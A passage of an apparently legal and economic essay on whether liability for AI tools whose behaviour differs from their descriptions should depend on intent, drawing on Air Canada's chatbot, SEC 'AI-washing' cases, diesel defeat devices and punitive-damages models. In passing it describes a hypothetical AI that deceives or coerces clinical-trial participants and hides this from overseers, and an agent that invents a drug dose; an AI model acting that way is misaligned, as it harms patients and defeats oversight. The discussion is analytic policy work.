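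Workado settled. The order prohibits accuracy claims that are misleading or lack competent and reliable evidence. The company must keep that evidence, post a description of it within a day of making a claim, and email eligible customers about the settlement. Most of these duties can last 20 years. The published terms include no fine or refund.

State of mind becomes more important when the FTC wants money for consumers. In *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* (2021), the Supreme Court ended the agency's practice of going straight to court for refunds under another section of the Act. One remaining route, section 19, requires a prior order and conduct that a reasonable person would have known was "dishonest or fraudulent". This test is objective, so a company that failed to notice an obvious dishonesty may still have to pay. TechFreedom (2021), a think tank, opposed letting the FTC recover money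 under the lower "unfair or deceptive" standard, arguing that the phrase is so vague that companies need fair notice of what it covers before they have to pay. That is a reasonable argument for making refunds harder to obtain than corrections, although customers of an honest but mistaken seller would bear the loss.

The FTC can sometimes act even when a company has made no false statement, because section 5 also covers unfair practices. A practice is unfair if it causes or is likely to cause substantial injury to consumers, they cannot reasonably avoid the injury, and the benefits to consumers or competition do not outweigh it.

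### A chatbot's wrong answer

Negligent misrepresentation requires carelessness, and usually some relationship between the person making a statement and the person relying on it. The best-known AI case is *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), a small-claims decision by British Columbia's Civil Resolution Tribunal. After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked a chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travelers. The chatbot answered that customers who had already traveled could apply for the reduced fare within 90 days of the ticket's issue. The answer linked to a page that contradicted it, and Air Canada later refused the refund.

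Moffatt had to prove five things:

- Air Canada owed them a duty of care.
- Its statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading.
- It made the statement negligently.
- Moffatt reasonably relied on it.
- This reliance caused a loss.

Air Canada argued that it could not be liable for information provided by its agents or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal called this "a remarkable submission". It found that the chatbot was part of the website and that the airline was responsible for everything there, so it did not need to ask whether the chatbot had intended or believed anything.

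The tribunal also found Air Canada negligent without knowing why the chatbot's answer was wrong, since the airline had not explained how the chatbot worked. The chatbot might have relied on an old policy or invented a new one. Air Canada pointed to the correct page but could not explain why customers should trust that page more than the chatbot, or why they should have to check one part of a website against another.

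Damages here are usually meant to put the claimant in the position they would have been in without the false statement. Moffatt had paid C$1,630.36 for two flights, which the tribunal calculated would have cost C$979.48 at the reduced fare. It awarded the difference of C$650.88, and interest and fees brought the total to C$812.02. The decision does not bind other courts, and no lawyer made much of a case for Air Canada, which didn't submit the contract terms it was relying on. A better-prepared company might show that it had tested the chatbot thoroughly and that reasonable care would not have caught the error.

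American courts often apply a narrower version of the claim. The *Restatement (Second) of Torts*, an influential summary of the case law, limits it to people who supply false information in the course of their business or another transaction in which they have a financial interest. Under this version, a hobbyist who publishes a free tool may not owe strangers this duty.

### What fraud adds

In a civil action for fraud, the claimant typically has to prove a false statement of material fact, knowledge that it was false or indifference to whether it was true, an intention that others would act on it, justified reliance, and a loss. The classic English case is *Derry v Peek* (1889). A tramway company's prospectus said that it had the right to use steam power. The company still needed official consent, which the directors assumed they would get, but the authorities refused. An investor who had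 bought shares sued the directors and lost in the House of Lords because they had honestly believed what they wrote. The unreasonableness of a belief can be evidence that the defendant didn't really hold it, but a false statement made in an honest belief isn't fraud, even if the belief was unreasonable.

AI authors often advertise features before building them. An author who mistakenly believes a feature works is in a similar position to the tramway directors, but one who knows that nobody has written it yet is not, even if they sincerely plan to write it next week.

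A known gap between a tool's description and its behavior can also amount to fraud. *Derry v Peek* established that motive is irrelevant, so the maker need not want to cheat or injure anybody. It is harder to show that the maker intended others to rely on the description, because the maker isn't aiming to mislead. But the *Restatement* also covers people who have reason to expect reliance, and a tool's description is meant to be relied on. If the description was true at first and became false later, the claimant may need to show that the maker had a duty to correct it. American and English law recognize such a duty in some transactions when a party learns that its earlier statement is no longer true.

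A buyer who proves fraud generally gets a larger remedy. The buyer can often cancel the contract, many US states allow punitive damages, and a clause limiting liability is much less likely to protect the seller. Criminal fraud can lead to prison, and prosecutors must prove intent beyond a reasonable doubt.

### Exaggerated AI and its investors

Several US cases involve similar false claims about AI but very different charges. In March 2024 the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US investment markets, settled with two investment advisers, Delphia and Global Predictions. The SEC (2024) found that Delphia had claimed to use its clients' data to make its AI "smarter" when it had no such capability, and that Global Predictions had falsely advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions $175,000. Both accepted a censure and an order not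 to repeat the violations, without admitting or denying the findings.

Delphia's case began to look like a known gap. Mayer Brown's *Securities and Exchange Commission Brings First Enforcement Actions Over "AI-Washing"* (2024) explains that the company admitted to SEC staff in July 2021 that it had never used client data in its algorithms. It corrected its official brochure the next month and promised to review its other material. Yet until August 2023 it kept telling investors in emails, press releases and social media posts that their data was improving its predictions. The SEC blamed an unclear process for approving advertisements, in which employees and consultants did not understand their roles. The people writing the emails may not have known the truth, though someone at Delphia clearly did.

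The SEC brought its charges under parts of the Investment Advisers Act that do not require proof of intent. In *The Robare Group, Ltd., et al. v. Securities and Exchange Commission* (2019), a federal appeals court explained that section 206(1) requires an intent to deceive, manipulate or defraud, while simple negligence is enough for section 206(2). The SEC used section 206(2) against both firms. That charge shows only what the SEC chose to prove, not that Delphia was merely careless.

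The *Robare* case also concerned what counts as leaving something out on purpose. Over eight years, Fidelity, a large broker, paid a Houston investment firm about $400,000 because the firm's clients held certain funds. The firm's two owners knew about the payments and their duty to disclose the conflict of interest, but for years their official forms did not describe it. The SEC found negligence under section 206(2). It also found a violation of section 207, which prohibits "willfully" omitting a material fact, because the owners had chosen the wording and filed the forms deliberately.

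The court upheld the first finding but rejected the second, because willfully filing a form that turns out to omit something is different from willfully omitting it. The SEC had to show that at least one owner subjectively intended the omission. Many component authors could make the same defense. They chose their descriptions' words on purpose and know what their code does, but neither fact proves that they meant to leave anything out.

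The court added that the same act cannot be both intentional and negligent. A claimant who is unsure which applies may therefore plead both as alternatives. Criminal law instead ranks mental states, so proof of purpose also satisfies a rule that requires only negligence.

Prosecutors made a much more serious accusation against Albert Saniger, the founder of Nate, a shopping app that supposedly used AI to complete purchases on any website. According to *Tech CEO Charged In Artificial Intelligence Investment Fraud Scheme* (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, 2025), Saniger raised more than $40 million while knowing that the app's automation rate was "effectively zero percent". Hundreds of contractors in the Philippines completed the purchases by hand. The indictment alleges that Saniger told employees to keep the rate secret, restricted access to the dashboard showing it,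 and falsely claimed that the secrecy protected a trade secret. In a parallel civil complaint, the SEC (2025) alleges that Saniger also sold about $3 million of his own shares and that investors lost tens of millions of dollars.

The criminal charges, securities fraud and wire fraud, each carry up to 20 years in prison and require proof of fraudulent intent. Some of the SEC's civil claims require less, because the Supreme Court held in *Aaron v. SEC* (1980) that negligence is enough under two of the three parts of section 17(a) of the Securities Act. Saniger could therefore be cleared of fraud and still be held civilly liable on the same facts. He pleaded not guilty in December 2025, according to MLex's *Former Nate CEO pleads not guilty to US fraud charges over AI claims* (2025). The case had not reached trial by June 2026, when Quinn Emanuel's *The First Real Test* (2026) listed pretrial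 motions for September and a court conference for November 5. The law firm describes it as the first case over claims about AI to head to trial rather than a settlement.

Other founders have been convicted. Quinn Emanuel also describes the former chief executive of Kubient, an advertising company, who pleaded guilty after allegedly inventing results for an AI fraud detector and was sentenced to a year and a day. Law360's *Founder Of Crypto Startup Block Bits Convicted Of Fraud* (2026) reports that a California jury convicted Japheth Dillman in August 2026. Dillman had claimed that his cryptocurrency company, Block Bits, had a working automatic trading platform. His lawyer had argued that he was not trying to cheat anyone.

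Compared with Delphia's, these cases involve much larger losses or direct personal gain, and prosecutors charged individuals rather than firms. Intent alone therefore doesn't explain the difference between Delphia's $225,000 penalty and a possible prison term.

### Diesel cars

German diesel emissions litigation is a closer comparison, because the courts changed the state of mind required for one kind of mismatch and then had to set a new remedy. Volkswagen had installed software that recognized the official emissions test and switched the engine to a cleaner mode during it. The car polluted more on the road. This was an adaptive fault, and the official approvals and certificates falsely described the car as meeting the rules.

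Buyers who had dealt with an independent dealer had no contract with Volkswagen. German negligence law generally protects interests such as health and property, but not money alone. Buyers therefore relied on section 826 of the Civil Code, which covers intentional harm inflicted in a way that offends good morals. A wrongdoer who foresaw the harm and accepted it meets the intent requirement, even without wishing to hurt anyone.

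In May 2020 the Federal Court of Justice, Germany's highest civil court, ruled for a buyer who had paid €31,490 for a used Volkswagen Sharan. The court treated the purchase itself as the harm, because nobody would knowingly have bought a car that the authorities might take off the road. The buyer could return the car and recover about €25,600, which was the price minus a deduction for the distance driven.

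The rule worked badly for a second group of cars, whose software reduced exhaust cleaning outside a certain temperature range, whether or not anyone was testing the car. Manufacturers argued that this protected the engine. In January 2021 the same court held that such a "thermal window", even if illegal, did not by itself show the necessary bad faith. To recover anything under section 826, buyers also needed evidence that, for example, the people responsible knew it was illegal and accepted that.

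In March 2023 the EU's Court of Justice decided case C-100/21, which concerned a Mercedes with a thermal window. It held that the EU's rules on approving vehicles protect individual buyers as well as the public. Each new car comes with a manufacturer's certificate stating that the car complies with the rules, and buyers are entitled to rely on that certificate. Member states therefore had to give buyers a right to compensation if an illegal device caused them harm.

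Three months later the German court allowed claims for negligence. If a buyer proves that the car has an illegal device, the manufacturer has to show that it wasn't at fault. If it can't, the buyer keeps the car and receives between 5 and 15% of the purchase price. The court thought that less than 5% would not be an effective sanction and that more than 15% would be disproportionate. For a car that cost €31,490, that is about €1,575 to €4,724. The Sharan's buyer recovered far more for intentional harm, but had to give back the car.

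The award can also shrink if the buyer has already had good value from the car. Let $P$ be the price, $D$ the initial award, $U$ the value of the use the buyer has had, and $R$ what the car is still worth. The final award is

$$D - \max\bigl(0,\; U + R - (P - D)\bigr)$$

and never less than zero. Suppose a buyer paid €30,000 and the court sets the award at 10%, or €3,000. The car was then really worth €27,000 when the buyer bought it. If the use and the remaining value add up to €28,000, the buyer has had €1,000 more than that, and the award falls to €2,000.

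German law now gives buyers a small remedy that is fairly easy to get and a large one if they can prove intent. The same structure could work for AI components, with one important difference. Courts can base a car maker's liability on a specific false statement, the certificate it must issue for each vehicle. Developers of MCP tools normally issue nothing comparable.

### How courts find a company's intent

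A company has no mind, so courts usually look for a person whose state of mind they can attribute to it. In *Robare* those people were the two owners. German law likewise attributes the intent of senior representatives to the company, and the Federal Court of Justice has refused to establish intent by combining facts known separately to several employees. If an engineer knows that a tool uploads files and a marketer knows that it is described as processing them locally, perhaps neither intended to deceive anyone.

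This protects companies from liability for lying when nobody lied. It also gives them a reason to keep those two employees apart. Negligence rules reduce that advantage, because under them a company should have a process for comparing its descriptions with its code. The SEC's complaint about Delphia's approval process is an example. Criminal law's treatment of people who suspect the truth and avoid checking has a similar effect, but only once somebody is suspicious.

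Claimants rarely have access to a company's internal discussions, so courts sometimes draw inferences against a company that doesn't explain itself. In the Sharan case, the buyer argued that Volkswagen's management must have known about a decision that affected millions of engines. The court required Volkswagen to explain who had made the decision and who had known about it, and accepted the buyer's account because the company's explanation was inadequate. In *Moffatt*, the Civil Resolution Tribunal drew a similar inference about the reduced fare, since Air Canada was best placed to prove the correct amount and submitted nothing.

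Conduct often reveals more than a statement about motives. The restricted dashboard and the instructions to keep quiet are central to the case against Saniger because they suggest that someone knew the number and how investors would view it. In *Robare*, by contrast, the judge who heard the witnesses thought their testimony and demeanor contradicted the idea that they had tried to defraud anyone. The SEC gave this significant weight, even though the firm changed its disclosure only after Fidelity threatened to stop the payments. Another judge might have viewed the same history less favorably.

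### The PDF tool under each rule

Suppose a law firm's employee uses MCP-PDF2MD to convert a client's draft contract, and the client loses a deal because the contract later leaks from the outside server. The description the model read was "Convert local PDF file to Markdown". The table shows how each claim against the tool's author would probably turn out on the known facts.

| Claim | State of mind required | Main remedy | Probable result |
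|---|---|---|---|
| Express warranty | None | Lost value, sometimes further losses | Fails, because nobody sold the tool |
| Deceptive practice (FTC) | None | Order to stop, with refunds harder to obtain | Uncertain |
| EU product liability | None | Compensation for injury, property or data loss | Fails, because a leak is not a covered harm |
| Negligent misrepresentation | Carelessness | Losses caused by relying on the statement | Weak against an unpaid author |
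| Fraud | Knowledge or indifference to the truth | Full losses, sometimes punitive damages | Fails without new evidence |

The FTC's case would depend on who counts as the audience. An undisclosed upload of confidential documents is clearly material, but the installation page names the service that does the conversion, and a reasonable person who set up the tool would have seen it. A colleague who only used the assistant would have seen neither that page nor the short description, which only the model read. The FTC's test refers to misleading consumers, and it is unclear how a court would apply it to text that misleads a consumer's software.

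Reliance causes the same difficulty in negligence and fraud. The law firm can argue that it relied on the description through the model it had assigned to choose tools. The reasoning in *Moffatt* helps the firm, because a user should not always have to check one statement against another from the same source. But the firm had to visit the installation page, or something like it, to get the access key. The client did not rely on the description even indirectly, and would more naturally sue the firm for failing to keep the contract confidential.

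A company that sold the assistant would be in a weaker position than the author. If it promised on its sales page that documents never leave the customer's computer, the firm could sue for breach of contract or warranty without proving carelessness, unless the contract excluded the loss. The seller might also owe a duty of care, and a single test with the network disconnected would have revealed the upload. The seller's belief that the tool worked locally would be a defense to fraud but to very few other claims.

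Fraud by the author looks unlikely because the installation page advertises the upload. If a message showed that the author had proposed leaving MinerU out of the short description so that more people would send documents, it would be strong evidence of intent to mislead. But it would not make the leak a covered harm under the EU directive or make a free download a sale, and the firm would still have to prove that it relied on the description.

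## Should liability for AI turn on intent?

Existing law makes intent decisive for some claims and irrelevant to others. Whether intent should matter for AI depends on the purpose of liability. Damages compensate people for harm and give others a reason to be careful, and a finding of liability can also express blame.

Intent hardly matters for compensation. If an AI tool uploads a client's contract and the contract leaks, the client loses the same deal whether the tool's author forgot to mention the upload or hid it. Intent matters a great deal for blame, because lying is worse than forgetting even when the damage is the same. Most of the disagreement is about deterrence.

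Economists usually analyze deterrence with a simple model, which Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, sets out. A maker spends $x$ on care, an accident then happens with probability $p(x)$, and it causes harm $h$. Society wants to minimize the total cost,

$$x + p(x)h$$

Under strict liability, the maker pays $h$ after every accident, so its costs equal this total and it chooses the best level of care. Under negligence, it pays only if it took less care than the court requires. If the court sets that standard correctly, meeting it is the maker's cheapest option. The model doesn't include the maker's intent under either rule.

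Strict liability still avoids two problems that negligence has. Under negligence, a court has to work out how much care was reasonable and how much the maker took, but it can't see some of that care, such as how often a developer rereads old descriptions. A careful maker also pays nothing for the accidents that still happen, so it may release more tools than it should.

### Objective standards for the people behind AI

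Ayres and Balkin (2024) argue in *The Law of AI is the Law of Risky Agents Without Intentions* that rules requiring intent "might immunize" the use of AI, because today's AI programs don't have intentions in the way people do. For example, a company could replace a salesperson, who might lie, with a program that on this view can't lie because it lacks intentions.

Ayres and Balkin propose two remedies. Courts could presume that a program intends the reasonable and foreseeable consequences of its actions. And where a person would be liable only for acting recklessly, knowingly or purposely, the people who design, maintain and use a program should instead have to act reasonably. Ayres and Balkin compare these people to employers, who are liable for what employees do on their behalf and for careless training or supervision. If a language model invents crimes and attributes them to a real person,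 they would treat the model as a defectively designed product. A court would then examine how carefully its designers chose the training data, tested the model and filtered its output.

Ayres and Balkin also explain why the law sometimes requires a guilty state of mind. In the United States, a public figure who sues for defamation must prove that the speaker knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded that possibility. Otherwise, fear of lawsuits would stop people from saying valuable things. Ayres and Balkin point out that a program has no liberty to protect and no fear of lawsuits. But the company behind it can fear them and may withdraw something useful. Ayres and Balkin think a negligence standard is flexible enough to avoid this.

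Their argument doesn't apply directly to a description that a person wrote, because people do have intentions. It matters more when a model writes the description or reports on its own work. Suppose a seller has a coding model write a tool and its description. The description contains a false promise that files never leave the user's computer, and no employee reads it before the tool is sold. A fraud claim would probably fail because nobody knew the promise was false, but under an objective standard the seller would be liable if it had skipped a reasonable check.

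This proposal could go too far if courts applied it to fraud. If an employee made a careless mistake, the seller could face a negligence claim but not fraud's larger remedies. The same carelessness shouldn't count as fraud just because the seller used a model. Ayres and Balkin apply their proposal in detail only to defamation and copyright, so it is unclear whether they would accept that result.

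They cite a US Senate bill from December 2023 that took a similar approach to securities violations involving AI. It would have replaced the intent requirement with strict liability unless the person took reasonable steps to prevent the violation. This form of strict liability is close to negligence with the burden of proof on the defendant, much like the rule German courts now apply to diesel cars.

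### Treating an AI system's conduct as intentional

Gervais and Nay (2026), in *The Phantom Agent*, think that denying machines any intent misunderstands how the law uses the concept. They argue that legal intent has never simply been a report of what goes on in someone's mind. In a well-known Virginia case from 1954, a man who claimed he had signed away his farm as a joke was bound by the contract, because the buyer had reasonably taken him seriously. Companies have no minds, yet courts convict them of crimes that require intent. A court could likewise treat an AI system's conduct as intentional for one legal purpose without deciding whether the system has a mind, and without making it a legal person. Gervais and Nay suggest five factors:

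- *Autonomy.* The system starts actions and chooses its methods without a person controlling it in real time.
- *Goal persistence.* It adapts to obstacles and keeps pursuing the same objective.
- *Induced reliance.* Its design predictably leads people to trust it.
- *Opacity.* Nobody, including its makers, can fully explain or reconstruct its behavior.
- *Deployment context.* It operates in a high-risk field such as health care or finance, or deals with children or other vulnerable people.

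They support the second factor with an experiment in which agents faced repeated failures. In 50 trials, no agent drifted from its objective, even when it gave up on the task. This is evidence that the agents behaved purposefully, but not that they tend to deceive.

Gervais and Nay oppose legal personhood for AI systems partly because nobody can meaningfully punish or shame an AI system, and partly because it could shift blame away from the people in control. They would divide responsibility among developers, deployers, integrators and users. In practice, this is close to what Ayres and Balkin want. The main difference is that Gervais and Nay would use the label "intentional" to stop any of them from using the system's autonomy as an excuse.

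Only the first two factors have much to do with purpose. The other three are good reasons to require more care or to make it easier for victims to prove their case. For example, Gervais and Nay suggest that courts could draw conclusions against a company that cannot explain the behavior of a system it controls. This makes sense whether or not the behavior was intentional.

The agent that invented a dose of Xarelto acted on its own, kept trying to complete its task and gave medical information, so most of the factors favor calling its false answer intentional. But the experiments on similar tasks suggest that fixed answer formats caused a good part of this behavior. The risk to a patient is reason enough to hold the developer responsible, without also claiming that the answer was intentional, which the evidence may not support.

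### Legal duties for agents

*Law-Following AI* (O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues, 2025) goes further and proposes imposing legal duties directly on AI agents. In high-stakes settings such as government, developers would have to design agents that refuse illegal orders. But many laws prohibit an act only when the person doing it has a particular state of mind, so the proposal needs a way to apply those laws to software.

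One of their examples closely resembles a false component description. The *Model Penal Code* makes it an offense to obtain property with a false or misleading written statement, but only if the person knew the statement was false or misleading, or was reckless about whether it was. O'Keefe and colleagues suggest that a court could infer what an agent knows, for instance by presuming that it knows everything it received as input. An agent that received a search result reading "Dose found: None" would then be presumed to know that the dose was missing. The agent's instructions, written reasoning and internal activity could also count as evidence.

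Alternatively, lawmakers could drop the mental element for agents. An agent that never makes a false statement while trying to obtain property complies with the law, whatever it knows. O'Keefe and colleagues argue that the public should care more about preventing harmful false statements than about whether an agent is morally guilty.

This works better as a design goal than as a standard for liability. No agent can avoid every false statement, because some of its sources will be wrong. An agent that repeats a tool's claim to work locally may have had no reason to doubt it. O'Keefe and colleagues offer a more workable test, under which an agent would break the law if a reasonable person with the same information and abilities would have expected the harm. This is essentially negligence, which depends on what the agent could have known but not on what it intended.

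### Harm that arrives by an unexpected route

Under a negligence rule, a developer might argue that nobody could have foreseen how the accident happened. Developers of AI systems will have many chances to use this defense, because a model can combine tools in ways that none of their authors tried.

Shavell criticizes a similar excuse in ordinary accident law. In one example, a dog drinks nitroglycerin left at a mining site and explodes, injuring people nearby. If courts excuse freak accidents, people have less reason to learn about the risks they create. Courts may also struggle to tell which accidents were foreseeable. And any accident looks almost impossible when described in enough detail, so the excuse, applied consistently, would abolish liability.

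The same reasoning applies to AI components. A particular sequence of tool calls may be new, but a developer can foresee that a tool with an undisclosed upload could expose a confidential file. The developer should be judged on whether that general kind of harm was foreseeable.

Liability does less to deter carelessness when the carelessness led to harm only by coincidence. Shavell describes a bus that was hit by a falling tree only because speeding had brought it to that spot at that moment. Speeding doesn't make falling trees more likely to hit buses, so excusing the bus company doesn't encourage speeding. Similarly, suppose a user picks a tool because its description exaggerates how well it handles tables, and a fire at the hosting company then destroys the user's files. The careless description didn't make the fire more likely, so liability for the lost files would do little to make descriptions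 more accurate.

### Harm divided by the chance of being held liable

Many makers don't pay when they should, because the victim never discovers the cause or decides that a lawsuit isn't worth the trouble. The basic model assumes they always do, but a maker that expects to pay only a quarter of the time has only a quarter of the incentive to be careful.

Polinsky and Shavell (1998), in *Punitive Damages*, therefore argue that a maker with a significant chance of escaping should pay more when it is caught. If $q$ is the probability that a court holds a maker liable when it ought to, the right amount is

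$$D = \frac{h}{q}$$

The maker then expects to pay $qD = h$, the full harm. For harm of $100,000, a 50% chance of liability gives damages of $200,000, and a 5% chance gives $2 million. The first $100,000 compensates the victim, and the rest is punitive damages, an award beyond the victim's loss.

The formula doesn't include intent. In *Penalizing Punitive Damages*, Calandrillo (2010) concludes that economics doesn't justify requiring intentional or morally outrageous conduct before a court awards punitive damages. A maker that may escape liability, whether by hiding what it did or by luck, has too little reason to be careful.

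The table applies the formula to four mismatches that each cause $100,000 of harm. The probabilities are only illustrative.

| Mismatch | Cause | Chance of liability | Damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| An advertised feature doesn't exist | Deception | 50% | $200,000 |
| An upload that appears in ordinary logs | Drift | 50% | $200,000 |
| An upload that happens only under heavy load | Drift | 5% | $2 million |
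| An upload disguised to avoid detection | Deception with concealment | 5% | $2 million |

Damages depend on how hard the mismatch is to detect and prove, not on why it exists. But $q$ can be low even when nobody hid anything. If a false claim costs each of 10,000 users $5, they may all notice and still not sue.

### Why concealment deserves a penalty

The formula supports a penalty for concealment more directly than a penalty for intent, because concealment lowers $q$. Suppose a maker can reduce its chance of liability from 50% to 5% by disguising an upload. If courts award only the $100,000 of harm, its expected payment falls from $50,000 to $5,000, so the disguise saves it $45,000.

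Doubling every award would strengthen the incentive to disguise the upload, because the disguise would cut the maker's expected payment from $100,000 to $10,000, a saving of $90,000. If the court instead takes the disguise into account and awards $2 million, the maker expects to pay $100,000 with or without it, and loses whatever the disguise cost.

Shavell similarly argues that a firm that dumps toxic waste at night should pay punitive damages, but a firm that causes easily noticed harm should not. Courts can also establish concealment more easily than motive.

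Craswell (1999), in *Deterrence and Damages*, argues that the multiplier is "almost never necessary". If a legal standard is clear and courts apply it without mistakes, any penalty large enough to make compliance the cheaper choice will work. A rule requiring makers to disclose every outside server that receives a user's files might come close to meeting these conditions, since honest makers could comply and pay nothing.

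Craswell notes that where standards are less clear, the chance of punishment usually rises with the seriousness of the offense. That gives makers an extra reason to behave well, so a smaller multiplier is often enough. But concealment can reverse this pattern, because the maker who works hardest to hide a mismatch may be the least likely to be caught. Craswell's case for smaller awards is therefore weakest when the maker has concealed the mismatch.

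In practice, $q$ is hard to estimate because nobody knows what share of harmful mismatches leads to a successful claim. Raising the estimate from 5% to 10% would cut the award from $2 million to $1 million. US constitutional law is also an obstacle. Punitive damages of $1.9 million would be 19 times the victim's loss, while the Supreme Court generally expects a single-digit ratio. The Court has also barred juries from punishing a defendant for harm to people outside the case, which is roughly what the multiplier does. Calandrillo considers these limits arbitrary and wants the Court to abandon its ceiling.

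Deterrence does provide one argument for considering intent directly. Polinsky and Shavell accept that punitive damages may be needed to remove illicit gains from malicious acts, even when the wrongdoer is certain to be held liable. *Economic Analysis of Punitive Damages* gives two related justifications, removing wrongful profits and protecting property rights, which fit the law's traditional focus on intentional wrongs. A company that wants people's documents can ask for them or offer to pay. If it gets them through a false description and later pays only for the harm, it has forced a sale at a price set by a court. An author who forgot to mention an upload wasn't trying to avoid asking or paying.

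### Punitive damages without malice

Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, also wants punitive damages without proof of malice or recklessness, but for a different reason. Some AI accidents could be large enough to bankrupt the company or stop the courts from functioning. Nobody could collect damages afterward, so the threat of damages doesn't deter anyone. Weil would make companies pay for that risk earlier, when a smaller accident reveals it.

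In Weil's example, an AI system runs a clinical trial and has trouble recruiting people honestly. It deceives or coerces them into taking part and hides this from its human overseers. The drug then injures 100 participants, who each suffer $100,000 of harm. The court also finds that deploying the system created a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe costing $1 trillion. The expected cost of that risk is

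$$0.002 \times \$1\text{ trillion} = \$2\text{ billion}$$

Dividing this among the participants gives each $20 million in punitive damages on top of the $100,000. The system behaved deceptively, but the company pays because it created the risk, even if its managers were honest.

The $2 billion is enough only if a smaller accident and a successful lawsuit are certain to follow whenever a company takes such a risk. If they follow half the time, the award would have to be $4 billion, because the harm is again divided by the chance of liability. Weil acknowledges that the approach works badly if small warning accidents are unlikely. In a discussion under *Tort Law Can Play an Important Role in Mitigating AI Risk*, Weil also concedes that companies might eliminate the warning accidents without doing much about the catastrophic risk. To address this, Weil would concentrate punitive damages on accidents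 whose prevention would also reduce the larger risk.

Estimating the chance of a catastrophe would be extremely difficult. Weil replies that regulators face the same problem when they decide how strict to be, and that a jury would at least know how one system had failed. This is a fair reply, although a regulator's mistake doesn't usually impose a $2 billion cost all at once. Weil would also require developers to carry insurance that increases with a model's dangerous capabilities, so insurers would have to estimate the risk before deployment. The chance of a PDF converter causing a catastrophe is presumably close to zero, so the proposal would mainly affect developers of the most capable models.

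### When damages are too high

Too much deterrence also causes harm. Calandrillo illustrates this with a company that can ship oil in tankers with one, two or three hulls. Its product costs $20 to make, and a spill would cause $100 of harm. The last two columns show the company's total cost, including expected damages, if it is always held liable.

| Hulls | Cost of care | Chance of a spill | Total cost if damages equal harm | Total cost with $1,000 of punitive damages added |
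|---|---|---|---|---|
| One | $0 | 10% | $30 | $130 |
| Two | $4 | 3% | $27 | $57 |
| Three | $10 | 2% | $32 | $52 |

If damages equal harm, the company chooses two hulls, which is also best for society. With the punitive damages, it chooses three hulls and has to charge at least $52. Of three customers who value the product at $60, $50 and $40, only the first will still buy it, although all three value it above its real cost of $27.

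The same award would be correct if the company escaped liability ten times out of eleven, since $100 divided by 1/11 is $1,100. The example is therefore an argument against awards based on outrage or a bad estimate of $q$, not against the formula. For AI components, excessive damages could lead makers to withdraw useful tools or give users too many warnings.

Penalties that deter too strongly are less worrying when they target deliberate deception. Society loses nothing useful if makers become too afraid to lie, but makers who are too afraid of honest mistakes may not publish at all. This is a good reason to reserve the harshest penalties for proven deception, as long as courts rarely mistake honest makers for liars.

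Weil expects strict liability to discourage an innovation only when the innovation's risks exceed its benefits, and would use grants or tax credits to support work that benefits the public. This argument is more convincing for a company that charges its customers than for a volunteer. A volunteer who releases a free tool receives almost none of its benefit, so even a small risk of liability may make them stop, and few can expect a grant to make up for that risk.

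Large awards also do little to make volunteers more careful because, as Shavell explains, people cannot lose more than they own. Damages of $200,000 and $2 million are about the same threat to an author with $20,000 in savings. Either might persuade a cautious person to publish nothing, while someone with no assets and bad intentions could ignore both. Shavell notes that the prospect of prison may still deter such a person.

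It makes more sense to put most of the liability on the company that chooses the component and sells the finished assistant. That company can test the component, buy insurance and pass the cost on to customers. Holding it liable would also prevent an evasion Calandrillo describes in the oil industry, where companies avoid punitive damages by hiring contractors who have too little money to pay them. An AI company could otherwise leave its riskiest functions to tools written by volunteers. Ayres and Balkin's argument about chilling valuable speech supports a narrower rule for the volunteers, who would be liable for deception and perhaps for known gaps, but not for ordinary drift.

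### Carelessness and fraud

Basing damages only on the chance of liability produces results many people would find unjust. In the table of four mismatches, an author who never knew that heavy load triggered an upload owes $2 million, while one who lied about a missing feature owes $200,000. Calandrillo would accept this, because juries can't consistently put a dollar value on wickedness. But most juries couldn't estimate $q$ very consistently either, and a legal system that treated the liar more leniently would probably lose some public respect.

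The law can avoid part of this conflict by making a company pay for hidden harm without finding that anybody was dishonest, and by reserving the word "fraud" for proven dishonesty. Polinsky and Shavell add that large awards against companies are a poor way to punish, because shareholders and customers often bear the cost instead of the responsible employees. Punishing individuals avoids this problem, and a finding about state of mind makes the most sense when it concerns an individual.

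Gervais and Nay would reserve criminal law, as a last resort, for people who knowingly expose others to serious and unjustifiable danger. Prosecutors wouldn't have to prove that anyone wanted the harm. An executive who released an AI medical assistant knowing that it made up doses whenever a lookup failed could be guilty even if they hoped no patient would be hurt.

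## How do incident records and reporting rules treat intent?

Suppose the client's contract leaks from the outside server and somebody enters the leak in a public database of AI incidents. Many of these databases have a field for intent. The correct entry for MCP-PDF2MD depends on the database's classification scheme, because in each scheme the word refers to a different part of the incident.

### Coding one leak under several schemes

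The best-known scheme is probably the causal taxonomy in MIT's AI Risk Repository, described in *The AI Risk Repository* (Slattery, Saeri and colleagues, 2026). It has three fields. Entity is the human or AI system whose decision or action caused the risk. Timing is whether the risk occurs before or after deployment. Intent is "intentional" if the risk is an expected outcome of pursuing a goal and "unintentional" if it is unexpected. Each field also has an "other" option for unclear or mixed cases.

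A maker who knows that a component's behavior differs from its description can expect some users to be misinformed, even without wanting that. The gap would therefore count as intentional here, as would outright deception.

In the MCP-PDF2MD case, the upload counts as intentional because it was an expected outcome of building the converter on MinerU. Its omission from the description counts as "other" because the reason is unknown. The leak was presumably unexpected, so it counts as unintentional. A coder must decide which of these events is the risk before choosing a value. Slattery and colleagues give a very similar example of unclear intent, a statement that external tools such as web APIs create privacy issues for applications built on language models.

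The AI Incident Database's *CSETv0* page describes an older scheme from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), in which annotators choose between "accident", "deliberate or expected" and "unclear". "Deliberate or expected" applies if the system very probably acted more or less as at least one person or entity responsible for it expected. MCP-PDF2MD did what its author built it to do, so the leak could count as "deliberate or expected" even if the author is honest.

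*A taxonomic system for failure cause analysis of open source AI incidents* (Pittaras and McGregor, 2022) leaves out intent. Its Goals, Methods and Failures taxonomy covers what a system was for, how it was built and the technical causes of its failure, such as "distributional bias". Annotators mark each entry "known" or "potential". These words describe the annotator's certainty, not what the maker knew. Because the public code shows the upload, an annotator could record an undisclosed data transfer as a known cause without knowing anything about the maker. Even with expert annotators, just over half of the entries for the first batch of 41 incidents were only "potential".

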